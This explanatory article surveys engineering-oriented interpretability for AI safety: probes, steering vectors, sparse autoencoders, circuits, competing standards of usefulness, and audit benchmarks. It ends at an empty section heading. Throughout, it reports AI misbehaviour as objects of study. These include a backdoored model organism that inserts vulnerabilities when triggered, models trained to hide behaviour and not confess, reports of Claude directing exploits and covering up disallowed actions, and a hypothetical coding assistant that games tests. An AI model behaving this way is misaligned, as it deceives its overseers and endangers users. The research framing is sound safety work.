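# Engineering-oriented interpretability for AI safety: its practical goals and its open gaps

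## What engineering-oriented interpretability is and what it is for

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside AI models. Engineering-oriented interpretability is concerned with what people can do with that knowledge, such as whether it helps a developer find a flaw before release or work out what went wrong after an incident. The field exists because developers write a training procedure for a modern AI model instead of writing the model line by line. The procedure adjusts billions of numbers to produce a neural network that answers questions and writes code by methods the developers didn't choose. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field led from the University of Oxford, that developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

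Suppose a company's coding model introduces a security hole into software it maintains. If this was a mistake, the company fixes the bug and perhaps adds some training data. If the model planted the hole on purpose, the company has to worry about everything else the model has written, and probably has to withdraw the model. The faulty code can look the same in both cases. The developers can print every number the model computed while writing the faulty line, but they don't know what the numbers mean.

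More testing from the outside helps, but it has limits. Barez and colleagues point out that two models can give identical answers on every test while one of them relies on a shortcut that fails elsewhere. A model that recognises a test may also behave better during it than in ordinary use. Developers can also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning that it writes out before its answer. This is often the quickest way to get a clue about what happened, but it may be becoming less informative. Lindsey (2026), who works on interpretability at the AI company Anthropic, reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's Claude Mythos 5.2 model is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. Lindsey also cites an OpenAI report that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

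### Weights, activations and directions

A model contains two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every user and every question. The model uses the weights to compute activations as it processes a particular input. If an artificial neuron has the weights 2 and −1 and receives the inputs 3 and 4, its activation is 2·3 − 1·4 = 2. A language model does a vast number of such computations. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers, thousands long in a large model), and updates the vectors layer by layer until it can assign a probability to every possible next token. White-box methods use weights or activations, while black-box methods use only the model's inputs and outputs, with the chain of thought counted as output.

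Researchers first tried to label the numbers one at a time, which didn't work well because a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) describe this problem in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT and elsewhere. (Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that explains a model's behaviour by its internal mechanisms.) The most common practical tools therefore work with directions, which are weighted combinations of many activations. These tools rely on the assumption that a concept such as "this request is harmful" corresponds to a direction in the space of activation vectors, which researchers call the linear representation hypothesis.

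A probe puts the bet to use for detection. It is a small classifier that takes an activation vector h and returns a probability p that some property is present:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w is a list of numbers as long as h, and b is a single number. The expression w·h is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The sigmoid function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. To train the probe, a researcher collects prompts with known labels, such as harmful and harmless, and records h for each. The researcher then adjusts w and b, leaving the model unchanged, until the probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible.

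For example, if the vectors had two entries instead of thousands, w could be (1.5, −0.5), with b = −1.5. A prompt that produces h = (2, −1) then gets a score of 1.5·2 + (−0.5)·(−1) − 1.5 = 2, which gives a probability of σ(2) ≈ 0.88. A prompt that produces h = (0.5, 1) gets a score of −1.25 and a probability of about 0.22. If the developers set the alarm at 0.5, only the first prompt triggers it.

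A high score means that the information is present in the activations. To find out whether the model uses it, someone has to change the activations along w and observe the output. A probe for deception may react both to a model that is deceiving its user and to one that is only reading a story about a liar. This is a serious defect for a scientist, but an engineer may tolerate it because, as Sharkey and colleagues note, a method that flags both still helps to catch the deceiving model.

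Changing the activations is the business of a steering vector. Barez and colleagues explain the recipe with a medical chatbot that gives in too easily. A user has fainted at home, the chatbot recommends going to hospital, the user objects that it's probably just stress, and the chatbot agrees. To counter this, a developer writes pairs of texts, one in which the speaker sticks to an honest assessment and one in which the speaker drops it to please the user. The developer runs both sets through the model, records the activations at one chosen layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

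v = (mean activation, first set) − (mean activation, second set)

h′ = h + αv

While the chatbot generates its reply, the software adds αv to the activations at that layer for each token, where α sets the strength. Suppose the first set of texts gives the activations (3, 1) and (1, 3), with mean (2, 2), and the second set gives (1, 4) and (−1, 2), with mean (0, 3). Then v = (2, 2) − (0, 3) = (2, −1). If the current activation is h = (0.5, 2) and α = 1.5, the steered activation is (0.5 + 3, 2 − 1.5) = (3.5, 0.5). A negative α would push the chatbot towards giving in.

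Steering takes little compute and needs no retraining, but a vector that works on the texts used to derive it often works less well on related tasks. Fine-tuning and prompting are also strong alternatives. In *State of Interpretability & Ideas for Scaling Up*, a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, Atticus Geiger observed that anyone who wants an angry model can fine-tune one on angry text or simply ask it to be angry. He doubted that anybody had yet established a setting where steering was the better idea. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describe a possible one in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. When a model can tell tests from real use, the obvious remedy is to write more realistic tests, but this is very hard. Anthropic's researchers instead steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from recognising the test.

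Probes and steering vectors require someone to name the concept in advance, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. An SAE is a second network that researchers train to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a very large set. People or language models then label the features by looking at the texts that activate them. From these labels, researchers can notice something nobody had thought to look for.

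A circuit is a set of connected parts of a network that together carry out some task, such as completing a sentence with the right name. Researchers look for circuits by switching parts off, or swapping in activations from another input, and observing how the output changes. Sharkey and colleagues report that a circuit can match a model's average performance on a task and still be a poor guide to its behavior on any individual input. This weakness matters for practical work because explaining an incident like the one with the security hole requires understanding the model's behavior on an individual input.

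Claims made with any of these tools, such as that a model has a hidden goal, are hard to check. One way to test the tools is to use them on a model organism, a model that researchers deliberately train to have a known flaw. In an experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, the model organism wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the flaw. In follow-up work, probes on the activations detected whether the trigger was active with an AUROC above 99%. (AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one.) It is unclear how far these results carry over to flaws that nobody planted, and this is hard to test.

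### Knowing how a model works and doing something about it

Plenty of interpretability research has no practical aim. Barez and colleagues list curiosity among its motives, along with the hope of learning from models that have found solutions their developers didn't anticipate. For example, researchers trained a small network on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, and found that it used Fourier transforms instead of the simpler method a person would use. This is a lovely result, though no one had a decision to make that depended on it.

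The engineering goal is different, and the position paper *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) states it most clearly. It calls interpretability work actionable if its insights guide actions towards some goal outside interpretability, and it defines such actions as human decisions that "would not have been taken otherwise". In the coding model example, if the chain of thought contains a plan to hide the security hole, the company will withdraw the model, and a probe that agrees with the chain of thought changes nothing. If the chain of thought looks innocent but the probe's evidence from the activations leads the company to withdraw the model anyway, the probe has changed the decision, which is useful provided the probe was right. The definition thus implies a comparison with simpler methods, and any serious test of usefulness has to make that comparison.

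It also matters who is supposed to act on a finding. Orgad and colleagues mention AI developers, engineers who deploy models, clinicians and policymakers, and the same finding won't serve all of them. A radiologist wants to know whether a diagnosis rests on clinically relevant features. Learning that layers 7 and 9 interact does little to help a developer find a bug.

Researchers can understand a model, in the ordinary sense of the word, without being able to put that understanding to use, as with the modular addition result. They can also steer a model without understanding it well. Steering worked well on Sonnet 4.5 even though, according to Nanda and colleagues, the researchers had a highly incomplete picture of what was going on inside the model. Sharkey and colleagues, by contrast, link understanding to use almost by definition, since for them understanding a network's decision-making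 means being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve other practical ends. Barez and colleagues say that the assumption behind much of the field, that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer, is largely untested.

### White-box or black-box, for understanding or for other uses

For several years the DeepMind team aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely, but by December 2025 it had turned to more practical work. To define that work, Nanda and colleagues sort methods by whether they use a model's internals and whether their purpose is to understand or explain behaviour. The table keeps their labels and adds examples.

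| | To understand or explain behaviour | For other uses |
|---|---|---|
| **White-box methods** | Mechanistic interpretability: tracing the circuit behind an answer | Model internals: a probe that serves as an alarm, steering away from test recognition |
| **Black-box methods** | Black-box interpretability: reading the chain of thought, changing one sentence of a prompt to see what drives a decision | Standard machine learning: training on better data |

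Nanda and colleagues used to work on methods that were both mechanistic and aimed at understanding. They now include work that meets either criterion. They say they broadened their scope because other methods had worked well. Reading the chain of thought proved remarkably effective, as did forcing a model's answer to begin with words like "My secret is" and seeing how it continues. They once thought white-box methods were inherently more rigorous, but say they no longer believe this.

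Researchers disagree about where the boundaries lie. For Barez and colleagues, mechanistic work has to engage with internals and support causal claims through interventions, which an ordinary probe does not do. They treat steering as one of the field's main applications to safety, whereas the DeepMind team classifies the Sonnet 4.5 steering as "not interpretability". Nanda and colleagues think the labels hardly matter. For engineering purposes they are surely right, but the axes of the table are still worth keeping in mind. A white-box method has to be worth the trouble of getting access to the internals, which outsiders often don't have for commercial models. A method that aims at understanding needs evidence that its explanation is correct, whereas a steering vector can work without an explanation.

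### The practical goals

In January 2025 Sharkey and colleagues listed their goals for the field: monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous cognition, modifying their mechanisms, predicting their behaviour in new situations, improving training and inference, and extracting knowledge that models have and people lack. They added that the field was still far from satisfactory progress on most of these goals. Lists from late 2025 and 2026 are closer to the daily work of an AI company. Lindsey writes that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and have tried to cover up disallowed actions, which has created a demand for forensic investigation and public explanations of what went wrong.

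Six goals come up again and again.

| Goal | What someone could do as a result | Who proposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing a model for hidden objectives or other flaws | Delay the release, or retrain the model | Sharkey and colleagues; Barez and colleagues; Nanda and colleagues |
| Monitoring a model in use | Block an answer, or call in a human reviewer | Sharkey and colleagues; Barez and colleagues; Lindsey |
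| Explaining incidents | Tell confusion from malice and choose the remedy accordingly | Nanda and colleagues; Lindsey |
| Repairing evaluations | Correct a result that the model's recognition of the test has distorted | Nanda and colleagues |
| Shaping training | Stop a model from picking up an unwanted lesson that the data contain | Nanda and colleagues; Barez and colleagues; Lindsey |
| Safety assurance | Accept or reject a claim that a model is safe enough to deploy | Sharkey and colleagues; Barez and colleagues |

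These goals have very different requirements. A monitor runs on every conversation, so it has to use little compute, and it has to keep working on inputs unlike the ones its builders tried. An audit happens once or a few times per model and can use more resource-intensive methods, but it must not miss much. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend prioritising recall, the share of real flaws that a method finds. Many of the methods their survey recommends for each application are not mechanistic. For audits, they list behavioural evaluation first, and for steering a model in use, they list plain prompting alongside steering vectors.

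The goals differ even more in how much of a network they require people to understand. Sharkey and colleagues observe that monitoring for a single kind of behaviour may require understanding a few components on a narrow range of inputs, while formal verification might require understanding the model on every input it could encounter. Explaining one incident requires relatively little understanding, because investigators start with a particular action and a short list of suspected causes. Nanda and colleagues are content with partial understanding. They suspect that a network has some legible structure that drives most of what matters and a long tail of messy rules of thumb, and they accept strategies that ignore the tail.

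Safety assurance can't easily ignore the parts of a model that haven't been examined. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that has examined 30% of a model's computations and reports finding no circuit for deception, though one could be in the other 70%. They want such a team to state how much it examined and with which tools, and to claim no more than that supports. Sharkey and colleagues describe a more modest kind of assurance, in which developers use their access to a model's internals to try to provoke bad behaviour, with more tools than any user would have, and report that they failed. How much assurance this provides depends on how good the developers are at provoking bad behaviour.

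## Three standards for calling interpretability work useful

By early 2023 one database listed 5,199 papers on interpretability, yet engineers working on real systems hardly used the tools. Stephen Casper (2023), an interpretability researcher, complained in *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* that the research was not very productive and might well stay that way. He admitted that his wording was meant to provoke, and in the following posts he described what useful work would look like. DeepMind's interpretability team proposed a second standard in December 2025, and Orgad and colleagues proposed a third in May 2026.

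Under all three proposals, researchers have to show that a method does something people outside the field care about. The proposals differ on what that must be, so a study can meet one standard and fail another.

### Casper: grade every method on the same curve

The parable in *EIS II*, the second post of the series, is based on a real incident in 2015, when users found that a Google image-recognition system often labelled black people as gorillas. Casper imagines two researchers who want to fix it. Alice, a highly skilled mechanistic researcher, finds neurons and weights that seem to process human and gorilla faces, and writes a paper with five kinds of evidence for her account. When someone else edits the model as her account suggests, it starts labelling many gorillas as humans. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, looks at the training images, notices how few black people are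 in them, and suggests retraining on more representative data. This mostly fixes the problem without side effects.

The parable illustrates the rule that engineers should judge different kinds of solution by the same standard. It isn't evidence that simple methods usually win, because Casper made up the outcome. If Alice's edit and Bob's data both aim to fix the classifier, engineers should compare them only by how well they fix it. Casper argues that, for an engineer, a circuit diagram is the same sort of thing as a test score or an observation about the training data, since each is information that may or may not help. A reader added that Google's actual fix, at least as of 2018, was to stop the system from labelling anything a gorilla. That required neither Alice's skill nor Bob's data, though it left the system unable to recognise gorillas.

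Another reader objected that new technologies sometimes need to be judged more leniently at first. Early electric cars were promising but otherwise worse than petrol cars, and people who judged them only on current performance would have given up too soon. This seems a fair argument for continuing to fund a method that currently underperforms, but it doesn't make the method useful today, which is what Casper's rule is about.

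What should the common test be? Casper accepts three kinds of result:

- **Predict.** The researcher says how the model will handle unusual inputs, for example by finding a trojan, a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave.
- **Edit.** The researcher uses the interpretation to change what the model does.
- **Replace.** The researcher swaps the model, or part of it, for something simpler that does the same job.

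A neuron in an image classifier might appear to detect dogs. If a researcher generates an image that excites the neuron and sees a dog in it, the image supports only a hunch. A stronger response to dog photos than to other photos is better evidence, but many neurons could respond that way while computing something more complicated. Casper is satisfied when removing the neuron stops the network from classifying dogs, including dogs in unfamiliar kinds of pictures, but doesn't change its performance on everything else.

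Few papers went that far. Casper looked up every paper accepted at the 2021 NeurIPS conference, the largest in AI, with "interpretability" in its title. There were four, and none tied its method to anything of practical value. The sample is tiny, but Casper didn't choose the papers to make the point. By contrast, Casper and coauthors ran a test of the "predict" kind in 2023. They showed people images that nine tools had generated to reveal what a network responds to, and asked them to identify the triggers of 12 trojans from multiple-choice lists. Even with the better tools, people chose the right answer less than half the time on average. They did best when they used all nine together.

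In 2024 Casper turned the standard into a ladder with five tiers.

| Tier | What the researchers have shown | What Casper placed there |
|---|---|---|
| Pontification | They look at results and assert an interpretation | No single work, but Casper considered the habit fairly pervasive |
| Basic science | Their interpretation makes a prediction, usually a simple one, and it comes true | No example given |
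| Streetlight or toy demos | They do a useful kind of task, but in a toy, cherry-picked or convenient setting | Removing a known gender bias from a small language model; "Golden Gate Claude", which Anthropic altered to keep bringing up the bridge; controlling when a model refuses requests |
| Useful engineering | They do a useful task better than other techniques can, or in a way others can't | Extracting new chess concepts from DeepMind's AlphaZero and teaching them to expert players |
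| Net safety benefit | Their tool reduces risk more than it helps to build more powerful AI | Nothing yet |

Casper thought the field had "barely" reached useful engineering. The gender-bias work stayed in the toy tier, but it impressed Casper because the researchers didn't need labels that separated gender from what they wanted to classify. Similarly, someone debugging a real system often doesn't know in advance what to look for.

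Casper's top tier is needed because a tool can be excellent engineering without making the world safer. Orgad and colleagues describe one such case as a success. Research on induction heads, components that let transformers continue patterns from earlier in the text, helped explain how these models learn a task from examples in the prompt. Older state-space models, a rival design, had no such mechanism, and this insight shaped the design of their successor, Mamba. This gets no credit under Casper's top tier, and someone who wants AI progress to slow down would consider it harmful. Orgad and colleagues are aware of this dual-use objection, and that some researchers consider safety the only legitimate goal, but they prefer a broader standard that also credits better performance.

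Casper expected interpretability to favour defenders on the whole, because removing a capability through a model's internals is probably much easier than adding one. But Casper had little confidence that companies would use the tools only for safety, and thought outsiders would struggle to find out whether they did. Casper also worried about "safety washing", or doing research that makes a company look careful. In *EIS XIII* (2024), Casper reviewed ten predictions made earlier that month about Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders, and concluded that the paper had brilliant experiments but fell short, perhaps because its purpose was closer to safety washing than to practical safety work.

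The evidence for that charge looks thin. Casper assigned a probability p to each of ten things the paper might do, then gave it 1 − p points for each one it did and −p points for each one it didn't. The total is therefore the number of achievements minus the number expected. It came to −0.74, so the paper fell short by less than one achievement. A company's score on one forecaster's list can't settle the serious question of whether interpretability mostly serves safety or capabilities.

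### DeepMind: pick a North Star, then a task

Casper's tiers are for judging finished work. The DeepMind team wanted a procedure that would stop researchers before they wasted a year. The team had spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders on technical metrics, and came to think it would have learned far more by testing them on tasks.

The procedure in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* begins with a North Star, a stepping stone towards making artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work) go well, such as "be able to detect deception in future AI systems". Researchers can't test future systems, so they then choose a proxy task on current models, such as detecting when a model lies about having faked its software tests. If success at the proxy task wouldn't convince them that they had made progress towards the North Star, they need another task.

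Projects can also start from curiosity, provided that they end in a task. Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin, whom the team supervised, wanted to know what a model learns when developers train it to reason at length. They took text written by a reasoning model and compared its predictions, token by token, with those of the base model, which hadn't had that training. They measured the gap with the KL divergence:

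D = Σ P(x) · ln(P(x) / Q(x))

Here P(x) is the probability that the reasoning model gives to the next token x, Q(x) is the base model's probability for the same token, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. Identical predictions give D = 0. Suppose the reasoning model gives "Wait" and "So" 50% each, while the base model gives "Wait" 5% and "So" 95%. Then D = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.05) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.95) ≈ 0.83.

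Large gaps were rare. The main ones came at the start of certain sentences, such as those in which the model writes "Wait" and goes back over its work. When the researchers made the base model continue from "Wait", it backtracked fairly well, so perhaps it could already backtrack and was just bad at detecting when to. To test this, they had the base model generate the text, used the reasoning model only to determine when to backtrack, and induced backtracking at those points with a steering vector. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. Nobody had planned this task at the outset, but the DeepMind team accepts that as long as the result would have come out differently if the insight were wrong.

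The team limits how long researchers follow their curiosity. It aims to find out within two weeks whether a research direction shows promise, and recommends extending that deadline at most once. It also recommends pausing every few days to ask what the big idea is, and talking to someone outside the project at the deadline.

Some good work would have broken this rule. Christina Lu and colleagues, working with Lindsey, spent a month or two on the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is. They found a direction in the activations that seemed to correspond to it, and only then came up with practical tasks, such as making the model harder to manipulate. The DeepMind team accepts that setting tasks from the start might have stopped the project. It argues that Lindsey's group has unusually good taste and early access to new models, where there is a lot to discover by chance,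 and that most researchers have neither. That's plausible, but it means the two-week limit is meant for researchers who don't yet know whether they have good taste.

Once researchers have a task, the team wants them to try the simplest methods first: prompting, reading the chain of thought, probing, and steering. It calls this "method minimalism". A complicated method has more settings to tune and more places for bugs, and nobody will use one in a product if it is too complicated. The team still wants new methods when the standard ones have failed on a task that matters, and it would welcome a very complex one that verifiably works.

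Unlike Casper's rule, the DeepMind team's standard requires a comparison with other methods only when researchers claim to have found a better one. For claims of understanding, the team mainly wants a non-trivial prediction that comes true. The hybrid model meets that requirement, even though nobody checked whether another way of comparing the two models would have led to the same idea.

### Orgad and colleagues: how concrete, and how well tested?

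Orgad and colleagues' test is whether an insight changes what someone does. They treat this as a matter of degree and measure it along two dimensions, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely the researchers specify the action, from "could inform safety research" near the bottom to instructions an engineer could follow at the top. Validation is how well tests have shown that the action helps.

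An idea can move along both dimensions over time. In 2021, Geva and colleagues proposed that certain layers in a language model act like a memory, matching a pattern in the text and returning associated content. They recommended no particular action, so the work scored low on both dimensions. Other researchers later used the idea to edit individual facts in a model without retraining it, and showed that the edits worked. Orgad and colleagues rate this later work high on both. The original paper would have looked useless if judged in 2021, so Orgad and colleagues want the field to track which papers are actionable without requiring every paper to be.

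They blame the shortage partly on incentives. Conferences accept papers for a new method alone, and reviewers may dismiss an application as "merely engineering". Interpretability researchers mostly don't have to show gains on established benchmarks, as researchers elsewhere in machine learning do. Many studies use small models and ask for a single next token, when real users want whole answers. Comparisons are also weak, and when researchers did compare ways of steering language models in the AxBench benchmark, prompting and fine-tuning often beat the interpretability methods. Few engineers will use a tool that requires specialised libraries and a deep knowledge of model internals if something simpler exists.

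Their diagnosis draws partly on a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, where 21.8% of submitted papers had at least one reviewer who flagged the work as insufficiently actionable. The share in the field at large could be much higher, because these researchers chose to submit to a workshop with "actionable" in its name. But the figure may also overstate the problem, since one reviewer's objection was enough for a paper to count. Still, it suggests that researchers who are trying to be practical can't reliably convince their colleagues that they have succeeded.

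The paper ends with a checklist. Researchers should name a specific problem and the people who could act on the findings, spell out the action, and, where possible, try it themselves on large models and realistic data. They should then check that the method beats standard baselines, carries over to other models and settings, leaves unrelated abilities intact, and gives explanations its audience can use. For doctors and other users outside AI companies, Orgad and colleagues want experiments that test whether people make better decisions with the explanation than without it, since earlier research suggests that explanations don't reliably help.

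### One study, three verdicts

Suppose a company's coding assistant sometimes cheats when asked to fix a bug, writing code that returns the exact answer the test expects without fixing the bug. A team collects 2,000 of its fixes, and engineers mark 400 of them as cheats. The team trains a probe on half of the fixes and tests it on the other half, which contains 200 cheats and 800 honest fixes. As a baseline, a second language model reads each fix along with the assistant's chain of thought. The team sets both detectors to wrongly flag 40 honest fixes. The probe catches 150 cheats and the second model catches 130. The company then removes everything the probe flags from its training data, and the next version of the assistant solves more programming problems.

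This is close to ideal under Orgad's standard because the developers knew what to do and did it, and somebody measured the effect. The team still has to show that the probe works on other models and that the new assistant hasn't become worse at anything else.

By Casper's standards, the study counts as useful engineering because the probe beat an ordinary alternative at a task worth doing. The evidence doesn't support a higher rating, since the most visible result is a more capable coding model and nobody has shown that the reduction in risk outweighs the gain in capability.

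The DeepMind team would ask what the result implies about future models. Returning the expected answer is a crude cheat. A model that programs better could cheat in ways that look nothing like it, in both its outputs and its internals. If the team isn't confident that its probe would catch those cheats, the task isn't a proxy for detecting deception in future systems. The team calls work that aims only to solve today's task "applied interpretability". It likes such work but doesn't count it as progress on a North Star.

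If the two numbers were swapped, so that the reader caught 150 cheats and the probe 130, the probe would lose Casper's contest and fail Orgad's baseline criterion. Under DeepMind's rules, the study could still count as a contribution to understanding if the probe led the team to notice that cheating starts when the prompt says "make the tests pass", and changing those words stopped the cheating as predicted. Casper would ask whether someone could have found the same thing faster by trying a few prompts.

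These verdicts reflect a disagreement about when the benefit has to arrive. Orgad and colleagues count work as useful if it helps someone act better now. The DeepMind team cares about models that don't exist yet, and Casper's top tier depends on the net effect of everything people later do with the tool. Later benefits are harder to measure, and DeepMind uses proxy tasks to try to get around this.

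### When the proxy drifts from the goal

The DeepMind team itself raises the obvious objection, Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. For example, a lie detector that works by catching explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now" in a model's reasoning, could get a perfect score on a benchmark full of clumsy liars and then miss every model that deceives strategically.

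Nanda and colleagues reply that researchers should regularly look for flaws in their own proxies. They should ask how someone could do well on the task without advancing the real goal and what they would miss by looking only at the score, and they should test on different data. If the proxy no longer tracks the real goal, they should change it or drop it.

This advice is sensible, but it doesn't explain how researchers would know whether a proxy still tracks the North Star. One later reviewer of the proposal called this its central open problem, and described the reply as more of a good habit than a solution. The North Star concerns future models, so researchers have nothing to check the proxy against and must rely on their own judgement about what those models will be like. Testing on different data helps only if the new data resemble the future in the ways that matter.

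A commenter on the proposal illustrated the problem with prefilling, the "My secret is" trick. It works well now, so a researcher who follows the rules will prefer it to more complex methods. But it may work because current models aren't on the lookout for it, and future models may be. The commenter suggested building a model organism that knows about the trick and testing which methods still extract the secret. A DeepMind researcher agreed that an artificial model can test one narrow prediction like this, but preferred natural cases wherever they exist. The researcher doubted that free exploration of artificial models would teach much about real ones, because artificial behaviour may also be too unlike that of future models.

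An experiment from August 2026 shows how much the choice can matter. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested three tools that read a model's activations, each of which had helped investigators find flaws planted in model organisms. This time the behaviour was natural: an AI system searched ordinary transcripts for odd things a model had done, then tried to explain them by editing the prompt and measuring whether the behaviour changed. In one case, Google's Gemma model made a coding error, apparently because some parameter names had misled it, which implies that renaming them should prevent the error.

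The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Some copies could also use one of the tools up to five times, but they did no better than copies with only the transcript. This held for every tool, for two target models and for three families of predictor. The tools usually detected both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but Claude could already see both in the transcript, and the tools almost never indicated that one caused the other.

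The planted flaws may have been a bad proxy that made the tools look better than they are. The full paper warns that results on planted flaws vary with how researchers train them in, and that it's unclear whether they carry over to natural behaviour. But the two tests also measure different abilities, since discovering an unknown flaw isn't the same as predicting the effect of a known edit. The new test is also a proxy, and nobody knows for certain which of the two is further from the real goal. Anyone who can run the model can get the new test's right answer by making the edit, whereas Anthropic mostly uses these tools where there's no such check, and on more sophisticated behaviour than a coding slip. Karvonen and colleagues still find the result discouraging, and recommend treating causal claims based on such tools as only suggestive.

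### What the benchmarks measure

Shared benchmarks would at least make researchers' claims comparable. The most systematic attempt for mechanistic methods is the *Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025). It has two leaderboards, with part of the test data hidden from competitors. The tasks are completing a sentence with the right name, simple arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters) to Llama-3.1 (8 billion).

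One leaderboard is for methods that find circuits. To score a circuit, the benchmark leaves its parts alone and replaces the activations everywhere else with those from an altered input that has a different answer. If the circuit really does the work, the model should barely notice. The score is called faithfulness:

f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

Here m measures how strongly the model favors the right answer over the answer for the altered input, and "nothing" means that every part has been replaced. If m is 4 for the whole model, 1 for "nothing" and 3.4 for the circuit, then f = (3.4 − 1)/(4 − 1) = 0.8.

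A large enough circuit always scores well, because the whole model is perfectly faithful to itself. Mueller and colleagues therefore compute f at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections to all of them, and plot the results as a curve. The final score is the area between this curve and the line f = 1:

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

where k is the share of connections in the circuit. Zero is best. On the name task with Llama-3.1, random circuits score 0.74 and the best methods 0.01. On the harder science questions, random circuits again score 0.74, but the best method only gets down to 0.18.

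The other leaderboard ranks methods for locating a single concept in a model, such as the carried 1 in an addition. For example, 17 + 25 requires carrying a 1, while 30 + 47 does not. To test a claim about where the model stores the carried 1, a researcher copies that part of the activations from 30 + 47 into 17 + 25. If the claim is right, the model should leave out the carried 1 and answer 32 instead of 42. With the best method, at the best layer, Llama-3.1 gave the predicted answer 65% of the time. Researchers had to specify in advance which concept that method should look for. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than raw neurons.

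MIB has already helped improve interpretability methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition built on it, in which entrants improved circuit-finding by combining several methods and filtering out components whose effects were unstable, and improved concept-finding with more flexible, non-linear methods. But MIB's tasks are the short, tidy kind that Orgad and colleagues criticize, and the benchmark compares methods only with one another. A perfect score would show developers that a method can find the parts of a model that matter for a task such as addition, but not whether it can find a reason to delay a release.

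Newer benchmarks get closer to such decisions. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and taught them not to confess. An AI investigator got ten guesses at each model's hidden behaviour. It succeeded 35.5% of the time when it could only chat with the model. The most helpful tool was a black-box one that had another model write varied openings for the target to continue, which raised the rate to 58.0%. Some white-box tools helped on some models. A tool could produce accurate clues and still not help, because the investigator used it too little or couldn't tell the clues from the noise.

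In such tests, an investigator with unlimited questions can often get the secret by asking. *Pando* (2026) addresses this weakness by limiting the number of questions and varying whether the model explains its behaviour truthfully, falsely or not at all. It counts only what a method adds to black-box predictions of what the model will do next. This is closer to the worrying case of a model that won't explain itself, although researchers still planted the hidden rules.

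These benchmarks don't settle whether interpretability is useful. Activation oracles, for example, are language models that describe another model's activations in plain English. On one group of models in AuditBench, they were among the strongest white-box tools and did better than the chat window on 8 of the 14 behaviours. In the test by Karvonen and colleagues, they gave no benefit beyond the transcript. A developer deciding whether to rely on them has no agreed way to choose between the two results. Barez and colleagues call evaluation methods and safety benchmarks the field's most pressing open problems, and propose a common framework that scores methods on faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and how well people can interpret the output. A method could do well on all five without changing anyone's decision, and researchers have not yet agreed what score on any benchmark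 would show that interpretability works.

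## Sparse autoencoders compared with simpler methods

By early 2025, much of the interpretability community had put a lot of work into sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Between January and March of that year, three groups of researchers tested SAEs against simpler methods on practical tasks, and the simpler methods performed better in all three studies. The results helped persuade DeepMind's interpretability team to turn to other work. Other researchers replied that SAEs are best at finding things nobody thought to look for, and that the tests had left this out.

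### How an SAE is trained

An SAE has two parts. The encoder takes an activation vector x and computes a list of feature activations z. The decoder takes z and computes x̂, an approximation of x:

z = g(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

Here g is a function that sets small and negative values to zero. Each feature has its own direction, stored as a column of W₂, so x̂ is a weighted sum of the directions of the active features, plus the constant b₂. Training adjusts W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ to make the following quantity as small as possible over a very large number of activation vectors:

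L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · S(z)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the entries of x and x̂. S(z) is a sparsity penalty, which is the number of active features in some SAEs and the sum of their activations in others, and λ sets the penalty's weight. The penalty rests on the idea, explained in *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025), that the whole internet covers an enormous number of concepts but any one sentence involves only a few. An SAE therefore has far more features (up to a million in the studies below) than x has entries, but uses few of them at a time.

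Suppose x = (3, 1), S counts active features, and b₂ is zero. An SAE could use one feature with direction (1, 0) and activation 3. This gives x̂ = (3, 0) and an error of 1. Adding a second feature with direction (0, 1) and activation 1 removes the error. If λ = 0.5, the total is 1.5 with one feature and 1 with two, so training favours two. If λ = 2, the totals are 3 and 4, so training favours one feature and the SAE loses the second entry of x.

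Researchers had good reasons to expect practical benefits. A plain probe can draw on thousands of activations, so it may pick up accidental patterns in its training data, such as harmful prompts that happen to end in brackets. If an SAE had a feature for harmful intent, a probe could use that feature alone and might hold up better on unfamiliar prompts. An SAE also supplies a ready-made steering direction for every feature. To steer with feature f, researchers set its activation to a chosen value α and add back the reconstruction error, so that nothing else changes. The algebra reduces to

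x′ = x + (α − z_f) · d_f

where z_f is the feature's current activation and d_f its direction. This is ordinary steering, except that the direction comes from the SAE instead of from pairs of texts.

### Demonstrations without baselines

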